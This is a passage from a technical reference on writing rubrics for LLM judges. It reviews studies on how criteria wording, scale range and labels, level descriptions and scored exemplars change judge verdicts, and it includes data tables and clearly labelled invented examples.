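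Some of the gain may come from how the benchmark measures agreement. It gives partial credit for near misses, so a score of 0.5 is never badly wrong, and a judge that hedges more often may look better without spotting more errors. The experiment also replaced one default with another, although Verma and colleagues elsewhere describe it as removing the instruction. It therefore does not show how the judges would score with no default.

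### Whether the judge uses the criteria

Everything so far assumes that the criteria guide the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) questioned this by trying to predict verdicts from the rubric alone. Their judge, a small 2024 model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether medical answers met individual HealthBench criteria. They trained a text classifier on about 43,000 of these criteria and the judge's verdicts. Without seeing the question or the answer, the classifier predicted verdicts on unseen criteria better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 after adjustment for the imbalance between passes and failures. The team found a similar pattern on about 2,500 criteria for research questions.

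This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is more likely to fail a criterion that demands an exact dose than one that asks for a polite tone, and a classifier could learn this difference even if every verdict was accurate. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and do not claim to have shown a cause.

They therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the two answers different verdicts only 37.7% of the time. In the second, they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another.

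The reversed criteria are weaker evidence than they seem, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against doing so. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both. The paired answers are stronger evidence, though a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them and some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The results are a good reason to distrust small judges on detailed medical criteria. They are weaker evidence about current models, and the tests with strict and lenient safety policies show that some newer judges respond strongly to a rubric's content.

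### How much detail helps

If a judge already has a general sense of quality that matches human taste, a long rubric may add little. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this with models from 2023 and 2024 on eight datasets of human ratings. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", and a third added a definition and a description of each score. The figures are correlations with the human ratings:

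| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo got almost all of its gain from seeing the criterion's name. The two weakest judges in the table benefited more from the full rubric, but Phi-3 Medium did worse with it than with the name alone.

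The full rubric helped more with unfamiliar criteria than with ordinary ones, a difference the overall averages don't show. On news summaries, where people rated qualities such as fluency, it raised the average correlation from 0.345 to 0.376. On creative stories with less familiar criteria, it raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.340. For criteria about the quality of the text itself, measuring how predictable the text was to each model, with no prompt, gave a higher correlation (0.51) than prompting did (0.44). Evidently, a model that generally prefers fluent, typical writing can appear to follow a rubric when human raters share that preference.

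*AgentJudgeBench* has a newer example of an unusual criterion. Under its rubric, the judge should check the names of a tool's parameters and ignore their values, which few readers would guess from the phrase "parameter structure". When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, agreement with the scoring program was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with the detailed rubric than with a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The free-form prompt also allowed any score between 0 and 1, so the prompts differed in more than detail.

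Among recent larger models, the value of a detailed rubric seems to depend on which model is judging. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities in 2026. They gave each model 27 prompts, combining three levels of rubric detail (none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric) with three scoring strategies and three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks. They calculated each prompt's typical error against the human marks, then estimated how much of the variation in error came from each of the three factors.

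Rubric detail accounted for 57% of the variation for Gemini (confidence interval 29% to 78%) but had no statistically significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Scoring strategy mattered most for those two models (35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude), and information about the spread of marks also mattered for Claude (24%). Rubric detail may still have affected both models, but too little to detect with 27 prompts per model.

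A full rubric did not guarantee good marking either. At one university, both the best and the worst combination of model and prompt included it. The best, with GPT-5.4, had a typical error of 9.7 marks. The worst, with Gemini, had 13.9, more than the 11.4 that would have come from giving every essay the average mark. At another university, the best combination used no rubric at all. Corsi and colleagues used the same essays to pick the best and worst combinations and to measure their errors, so the gaps would probably shrink on new essays. They have set aside 611 essays to test this.

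### Choices when drafting

Most of this evidence concerns how often verdicts change, and much less of it shows which wording is more accurate. It still supports several choices:

- Treat moving an exception as a change to the rule. There is no good evidence on whether exceptions belong beside the rule or in a section of their own, so it makes sense to pick one layout and keep it.
- State what the judge should do when a case is unclear, and base that default on which error costs more. Check it on weak answers as well as strong ones.
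- Replace instructions about tone with the fault that should lower the score.
- Store version numbers, dates and approval notes outside the text that the judge receives.
- Spend words where a sensible reader would otherwise guess wrong. "Fluency" may need only its name, but an unusual rule needs a definition.
- Make one kind of change at a time. If a rule needs both tightening and reorganizing, separate edits show which of them moved the verdicts.

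Here is an invented rule before and after a revision along these lines:

```
BEFORE
Medicines policy v3.2, approved 4 May.
Be a strict but fair reviewer.
Answers about medicines should be well supported.

AFTER
Reject an answer that states a dose without naming a source,
unless the question already gave that dose.
If it is unclear whether the answer names a source, reject it.
```

The new version is a different rule, so many verdicts should change. It also makes rejection more likely in doubtful cases, but through a sentence that a reviewer can see and dispute.

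## Choosing the scale and describing its levels

After settling the criteria, the writer of a judge prompt must choose how many levels the scale has, which numbers it covers, what to call the levels and how fully to describe them. Each choice can change the scores even if the criteria stay the same.

### How many points

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found in *JudgeSense* that rewording the prompt reduced agreement about three times as much on coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as on factuality, a yes-or-no question. To check how much of that gap came from the five-point scale, they relabelled the existing scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", then recalculated the loss of agreement for the same 19 judges. The loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

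Scores change more often on scales with more levels because there are more boundaries to cross. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for a set of answers are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and it rounds each one up to get a final score from 1 to 5. A rewording that raises every unrounded score by 0.2 changes the final score of any answer that was less than 0.2 below a boundary. That is 16% of the answers with all four boundaries, but only 4% on a two-level scale that keeps just the boundary between 3 and 4.

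The JudgeSense loss fell by 59%, less than the 75% in this example, possibly because 4 was the most common human score and many summaries may have been close to the one remaining boundary. The calculation relabels existing scores, so it may not predict how a judge would behave if it had to answer "high" or "low" from the start.

A two-point scale gains this apparent stability by recording less detail. If a rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering "yes" from 95% to 55%, the verdict at temperature zero is still "yes". On a five-point scale, the same loss of confidence might turn a 5 into a 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn against trusting binary judges more just because their verdicts change less. A two-point scale also cannot separate an adequate answer from an excellent one, which matters if the verdicts are used to pick the best of several acceptable answers.

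Averaging repeated runs can restore some of the detail lost on a coarse scale. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, used three prompts to have GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B judge solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10, on a scale from 0 to 7, or simply as correct or incorrect. Averaged over 64 runs, the binary verdicts ranked the solutions almost exactly as the ten-point scores did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 for the two models. An average of 64 binary verdicts can take 65 values, whereas a single verdict can take only two. But this method requires 64 calls per answer, and it adds no detail if the judge returns the same verdict on every run for a given answer.

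Extra levels are useful only if the judge can tell them apart. In 2024 the developers of ELITR-Bench, a benchmark of questions about meetings, compared GPT-4's ten-point scores with human scores and found that GPT-4 distinguished only three levels of quality (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10). *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) gives this finding as its reason for scoring answers 0, 1 or 2.

More recent judges did slightly better on finer scales in a study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. After conversion to a common range of 1 to 7, the average error against human ratings was 0.44 points on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 on two seven-level scales. However, each human rating was an average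 over 10 or 15 people, and a judge limited to whole numbers can't match an average such as 4.4. Rounding alone would put a perfect judge off by about a quarter of a point, so the finer scales had an advantage that had little to do with how well the models judged.

How the verdict will be used is a better guide to choosing a scale than any of these comparisons. A filter that accepts or rejects needs two levels, while a ranking needs more levels or more runs.

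### Which range

A scale from 0 to 5 can record as much detail as one from 0 to 100 if the judge may use decimals. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, allowed fractional scores on every scale, so their comparison tests the range of numbers, not the number of levels. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with about a week or more between scales. Six language models scored the same items on the same scales at temperature 1: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

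The team averaged the students' scores and the judges' scores for each item, then compared the two sets of averages using an intraclass correlation. Unlike a rank correlation, this measure falls when the judges score everything a point too high.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
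| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| General questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but its overall lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013, and the team gives no margin of error for it. The best scale also varied by judge. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the students best on 0 to 5, Llama 3.3 tied, and Mistral 7B did clearly better on 0 to 100 (0.643 against 0.596).

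The weak result for 0 to 10 is more consistent, but the students may have partly caused it. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0 to 10 than on either of the other scales. These results make 0 to 5 a reasonable starting point for a new rubric, but they are a poor reason to replace a 0-to-100 scale that already works.

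Replacing a scale also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Li, Zhao and colleagues had each judge score the full benchmarks (5,497 items) on all three scales, then converted the results to a common range. Average agreement between a judge's own scores across scales was 0.958 on moral choices but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. Some of the disagreement is noise, but how much is unknown because no judge scored the items twice on the same scale. Still, multiplying old scores by 20 may not give the scores the judge would have given on a scale of 0 to 100.

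Even the starting number can matter. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five levels and shifted the numbers attached to them. The judges were small models from 2024, which scored the coherence of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations with human scores:

| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
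| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The models seem to be biased towards particular numbers. Qwen2.5 7B leaned towards 2 on both the 0-to-4 scale, where 2 is the middle level, and the 2-to-6 scale, where it is the worst. Llama 3.1 8B gave mostly 4s on the 2-to-6 scale. Fujinuma reduced the effect by subtracting part of a smaller related model's preference for each number from the judge's own, assuming that models from the same family share the same biases. Averaged over the four ranges, this raised the correlation for Qwen2.5 14B from 0.392 to 0.438. The method requires access to the models' probabilities, and the experiment does not show whether large current judges have the same problem.

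Current judges react to a scale centred on zero. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, a scale from −3 to 3 led judges to overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on the common 1-to-7 range. Changing only the scale moved one judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. With the centred scale excluded, the choice of range moved average toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points. The centred scale probably raises ratings because zero suggests "neutral". That suits sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, but toxicity starts at none, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3, not 0.

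The range can also change which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models for sentiment on the seven-level scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. A team that compares judge models on one scale and then deploys the winner on another may pick the wrong model.

### The order and names of the levels

The fullest test of how a scale looks on the page is the one by Li and colleagues at Ant Group. Their baseline prompt described five levels, listed from 1 to 5, and gave no reference answer. They then changed one feature at a time:

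- they listed the levels from 5 to 1
- they listed the levels in random order
- they replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A
- they replaced the numbers with the Roman numerals i to v
- they added a scored reference answer, which is a separate topic

Five judges from 2024 and 2025 scored four datasets at temperature zero. BiGGen Bench has 2,780 answers and FLASK has 2,001, both with human scores. MT Bench and Vicuna Bench have 320 answers each, and the team used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard for these. For each change, the team measured the flip rate, the average size of the score change, the correlation with the standard scores, and how often the judge gave each score.

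These are the flip rates on BiGGen Bench:

| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

None of these changes alters what a level means, yet the smallest changed about one score in six. The team didn't repeat the baseline prompt, so these figures include the judge's run-to-run noise and are not excess flip rates. Most score changes were small. When reversing the levels changed GPT-4o's score, the average change was 1.2 points.

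The rank correlations with human scores on the same dataset changed much less:

| Judge | Baseline | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
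| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |

Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores and slightly improved its correlation with human ratings. On MT Bench, using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores, while its correlation with GPT-4.1 rose from 0.696 to 0.716. Checking only the correlation would not have revealed that about half the scores had changed.

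No set of labels suited every judge. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation on all four datasets. Roman numerals did the same for GPT-4o, though the gain on FLASK was negligible. Both lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation on all four.

Li and colleagues conclude that rubric writers should depart from convention, for example by listing levels from 5 to 1 or using letters, but should avoid random order. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the gains are between 0.01 and 0.03, and reversing the levels lowered GPT-4o's correlation on MT Bench and Vicuna Bench. Random order gave GPT-4o its best result on BiGGen Bench. A developer with human labels could test a reversed list on the judge in use. A developer without them has little reason to expect an unusual layout to improve accuracy.

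The judges also gave some scores much more often than others. Under the baseline prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. Changing the order or the labels left these patterns largely intact for every judge except Qwen3-8B, so many of the individual flips must have cancelled out. This is somewhat reassuring about directional bias, although the study does not report how many scores rose and how many fell.

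### Avoiding or crowding the ends

Some judges rarely use the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 clock drawings from a common screening test for cognitive impairment. The prompt described all six levels, from 0 for a drawing unrecognizable as a clock to 5 for an accurate one. The judges tended to raise 0s to 1 and lower 5s to 4.

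Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inward, so any imperfect rater will show some of this pattern. But the judges also gave too few 0s and 5s overall, while the best image models that the team trained on human scores came close to the human distribution. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five per level, did not remove the effect, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt.

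This tendency can matter a lot when a threshold turns scores into decisions. In this test, a score of 3 or below counted as a sign of impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the human score on 82% of drawings, yet it correctly cleared only 28% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. GPT-5 cleared 81%. The test used images, so the figures may not apply to judges of written answers, but the same problem could arise wherever a cut-off lies near one end of a scale.

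Other judges give most answers scores near one end of the scale. On the mathematics solutions described above, Son and colleagues found that two Qwen3 judges scored most solutions close to 10, even though more than half of the model-written solutions were wrong. With the same prompt, the GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. When scores are bunched together, it is harder to separate good answers from bad ones in a single run. Averaging 64 runs seems to have largely offset this problem, since the larger Qwen3 judge separated correct from incorrect solutions almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B (69.5 against 71.4, where 50 is chance).

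A developer can spot both habits by counting how often the judge gives each score and comparing the counts with human scores on the same items. A judge that never gives a 1 or a 5 is using only three points of a five-point scale.

### Describing every level or only the ends

If a rubric describes only the ends of the scale, the boundary between a 3 and a 4 depends on the judge model and may move when the model changes. Describing every level makes the boundaries explicit but adds wording that a later edit can disturb.

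Direct evidence on this choice is weak because the available comparisons change other things too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with a long one that described every level. With the long prompt, agreement with people (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity but stayed at about 0.96 on sentiment. Much of the toxicity gain came from correcting the misreading of the centred scale, which suggests that descriptions help most where a model could misread the numbers alone. But the long prompt also added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples, any of which could explain the gain.

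More detail can also change the direction of a judge's errors. In a second test, the same ten models decided whether 600 answers to hard exam questions matched the correct answer. With the minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. With a detailed prompt the share was 52%, and nine of the ten models became stricter. This shift is not visible in accuracy, which hardly changed and averaged 96.5% across all the prompts. At that rate a judge makes about 21 errors, so wrongly accepted answers fell only from roughly 17 to 11.

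A single description can have the same kind of effect. In the example prompt at the start of this reference, a 3 is "Correct, but missing a step the person needs." Suppose the prompt has no exemplar, and an editor who wants shorter sentences removes two words from the description of a 4:

```
BEFORE
4  Correct, with a small gap that the person could easily fill.

AFTER
4  Correct, with a gap that the person could fill.
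```

A missing step is also a gap that most people could fill, by looking it up. The judge might now score six invented answers to the wine-stain question like this:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every step and explains each one | 5 | 5 |
| Gives every step | 5 | 5 |
| Omits treating the stain before the wash | 3 | 4 |
| Says to treat the stain, but not with what | 3 | 4 |
| Recommends tumble-drying first, which can set the stain | 2 | 2 |
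| Explains how to choose a red wine | 1 | 1 |

The answers are still in the same order, with the same ties, so the rank correlation with any set of human scores is unchanged. But the average has risen from 3.17 to 3.50. If the system shows users every answer that scores at least 4, it now shows four of these answers instead of two, and both of the new ones lack something the user needs.

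## Adding scored examples

When the description of a score level leaves a boundary vague, an exemplar can clarify it by showing a case with its verdict. In the example prompt at the start of this reference, the phrase "small gap" doesn't make clear whether an answer with one missing step gets a 3, but the wine-stain exemplar shows the judge that it does.

Scored examples can bring a model's marks much closer to those of human markers. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick mark two sets of school essays, with three scored examples in each prompt. They measured agreement with human markers by weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Removing the examples lowered weighted kappa from 0.64 to 0.51 on essays about patience and from 0.66 to 0.50 on essays about laughter.

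But a set of exemplars also gives the judge information that the developer may not have meant to include:

- a mix of verdicts, which can suggest how often to accept
- a reference level, because each score is a number to compare other answers with
- a choice of topics, which may help on similar cases and mislead on others

### When most of the examples are acceptances

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested the mix of verdicts using a video model's answers to questions from two collections. The correct answers are often short phrases in NExT-QA and mostly single words in MSVD-QA. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, read the question, the correct answer and the video model's answer, then accepted or rejected the video model's answer.

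The judge prompt contained four exemplars, each with a question, correct answer, model answer and verdict. The team gave the judge the same answers each time and changed only the exemplars. Two people labelled 200 answers each from NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the rest.

In this table, a false accept is an answer that the judge accepted and the humans rejected, and a false reject is the opposite:

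| Dataset | Exemplars that accept | Judge accepted | Humans accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, first set | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
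| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4, second set | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With three accepting exemplars, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The judge stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate when given three rejecting exemplars. The accepting exemplars led to 73 errors on NExT-QA, between the 69 and 82 from the two balanced sets, so counting errors would not have revealed the bias toward acceptance.

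On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of answers with the accept-heavy exemplars and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets. A benchmark that reports the judge's acceptance rate as accuracy would have shown a gain of 27 points.

This is strong evidence that exemplars can shift a judge's verdicts, but weaker evidence about how much their mix of verdicts contributes. The team drew the exemplars from NExT-QA and reused them on MSVD-QA, so both jumps come from the same four examples, and something else about those four could be partly responsible. For example, two of their questions were about the timing of events and one was about causes, while the other sets had the reverse.

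Ahmad and colleagues reply that the acceptance rate differs by only about nine points between question types, too little to explain the jump. However, that difference is between types of question being judged, so it does not show the effect of changing the questions in the exemplars.

A smaller test with a single exemplar found an effect in the same direction as the main result. On the full test sets, two accepting exemplars produced average acceptance rates of 61.0% on NExT-QA and 78.4% on MSVD-QA, compared with 55.9% and 71.0% for two rejecting ones. The NExT-QA results overlap, however, since one of the accepting exemplars gave 58.4% and one of the rejecting ones gave 58.7%. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, and nobody has yet repeated the test with a larger judge or a five-point scale.

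### Why the effect may go one way

The judge in this study scores "Yes" and "No" and returns the answer with the higher score. Work on GPT-3 in 2021 found that a model tends to favour the label that most of its examples carry, a tendency known as majority-label bias. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this bias adds to the judge's existing lean towards acceptance, so accepting examples reinforce that lean while rejecting examples first have to overcome it.

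A sketch with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that an accept-heavy set adds 1 to every yes score and a reject-heavy set subtracts 1:

| Answer | Yes score | No score | Balanced set | Accept-heavy set | Reject-heavy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B | 3.5 | 1.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| C | 3.2 | 1.7 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
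| D | 2.2 | 2.6 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| E | 2.0 | 2.7 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| F | 1.0 | 4.0 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The two shifts are the same size, but the accept-heavy set raises the number of acceptances from three to five, while the reject-heavy set leaves it at three, because the judge's acceptances have wide margins and most of its rejections have narrow ones.

In this sketch, the judge's lean towards acceptance affects the margin between its yes and no scores, but need not change its acceptance rate. On the study's balanced sets, the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the human rate in three cases out of four, which seems at odds with a judge that already leans towards acceptance. Narrow rejections would explain both results, but this remains a guess because the team did not record the yes and no scores.

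If the explanation is right, a judge that rejects by wide margins and accepts by narrow ones would show the opposite pattern. Rejecting exemplars would make it much stricter, while accepting exemplars would make it hardly more lenient. An unbalanced set could therefore lower scores as well as inflate them.

### How much depends on which examples

Ahmad and colleagues also drew several sets of exemplars at random to see how far the results depended on the draw. The figures are the shares of answers that the judge accepted on the full test sets:

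| Dataset | No exemplars | One exemplar, five draws | Four exemplars, four draws | Four exemplars, accept-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 55.1% | 53.1% to 71.2% | 53.6% to 57.9% | 82.2% |
| MSVD-QA | 77.7% | 65.0% to 78.7% | 66.4% to 68.5% | 82.7% |

The first single exemplar drawn raised the NExT-QA rate by 16 points. A developer who tested only that exemplar would have reported a large effect. Over all five draws, the average rise was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.13).

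Sets of four exemplars gave much steadier results, apart from the accept-heavy one. Some of the variation may come from the model that answered the questions, because it saw the same exemplars as the judge. It gave identical answers under every prompt to the 200 human-labelled questions in each collection, but the team does not report whether it did so on the full test sets.

### Reference answers with a score attached

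*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes a judge prompt that shows other answers to the question being judged, with the scores people gave them, and tells the judge to "Use them as calibration anchors."

Li and colleagues at Ant Group tested how the score attached to a reference answer affects judging. They used two human-scored benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, which came with a full-mark reference answer for each question. For levels 1 to 4, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns writing an answer to fit the level's description and checking that it did.

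References scored from 1 to 4 moved the judges' scores towards the reference's score, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. Shown an answer marked 2, for example, these judges gave more 2s. A full-mark reference did not cause a similar increase in 5s, but it changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench and 45.6% on FLASK compared with a prompt that had no reference. Reversing the order of the scale levels changed about half as many of GPT-4o's scores. For the other four judges, the full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of scores.

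The full-mark reference also gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores. Without a reference, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.567 on BiGGen Bench and 0.553 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, it rose to 0.605 and 0.634, though the vote may account for part of the gain.

A likely reason is that a full-mark reference gives the judge a correct answer to check facts and steps against, while a reference scored 2 gives it only a flawed answer and a number. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text's quality, because language models wrote the weaker references and the full-mark ones came with the benchmarks. Adding a full-mark reference is often worthwhile, but scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

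A number can also move scores when it carries no information about the answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random previous score, always below the pass mark of 4.

Average scores fell for seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of scores reaching the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. Adding the extra lines changed scores markedly, but changing the previous score from one failing value to another had little effect. A warning to disregard the information did not reduce the shift in scores.

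These scores were presented as earlier marks for the same text, so the result is only indirect evidence about exemplars. The judges also could not know that the scores were random, and a person might reasonably give some weight to an earlier reviewer's mark. Still, a developer who leaves old scores in the prompt when a revised answer is judged can expect lower marks.

### High, low and mixed examples

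Developers sometimes add an example only to set the level of the scale. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, call this calibration context and test it with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and gets the question right if the correct answer alone has the highest score.

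They added an example from another question, either a good answer (high), a bad one (low) or one of each. A fourth version took the example from a different category of question. The table gives the share of questions that the judge got right, using one call per answer or the average of eight:

| Calibration example | One call | Change (points) | Eight calls | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
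| None | 71.7% | | 81.5% | |
| High | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.0% | −0.5 |
| Low | 73.8% | +2.1 | 81.7% | +0.2 |
| Both | 72.8% | +1.1 | 81.5% | 0.0 |
| Different category | 72.4% | +0.7 | 81.7% | +0.2 |

With one call to the judge, adding a scored example produces gains of 0.7 to 2.1 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. There is no gain when eight calls are averaged. Lail and Markham conclude that an example makes scores less noisy, so it adds nothing once averaging has removed most of the noise.

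The test is a limited measure of calibration for two reasons. GPT-5.4 itself scored each example, so the example could not bring the judge closer to a human standard. The result also depends only on which answer scores highest, so an example that raised all four scores equally would usually leave it unchanged.

Huynh and colleagues compared examples with human scores, which is closer to what most developers need. Their main task was to mark transcripts of admissions interviews for healthcare courses, on nine criteria and a scale from 1 to 7. The judge was Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which tended to score too high. They took low, medium and high examples from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of human scores. These are some of the results for one interview question:

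| Examples | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
| Three high | 0.280 |
| Three medium | 0.299 |
| Three low | 0.329 |
| One low, one medium, one high | 0.363 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 |
| Four high | 0.212 |

Every set of three examples worked better than none, and a set with mixed scores worked best. High-scoring examples probably helped least because they didn't correct the judge's tendency to score too high. The team found that with four or more examples, scores leaned heavily towards the score of the last one. The ranking is plausible, but the results come from a single question and have no margins of error, so a difference such as 0.363 against 0.329 may not hold elsewhere.

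Showing a judge examples of every score does not always lead it to use the full range. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked six judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2. The study then added five human-rated examples, one for each score.

On the images with Chinese subjects, 1s and 2s made up 12.7% of ratings without examples and 10.9% to 12.7% with them. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Whether the ratings on the examples came from American or Chinese raters made little difference. Taste in food and clothing is harder to define than a missing step in an answer, so examples may help more where the rubric is clearer. But a developer who adds a 1-point example to make a judge stricter should check that low scores become more common.

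### Choosing, balancing and rotating exemplars

The first decision is whether to include exemplars. They made a large difference to the Llama judges that marked essays and interviews, but little difference to GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2. Running the judge without them costs little and shows what they add.

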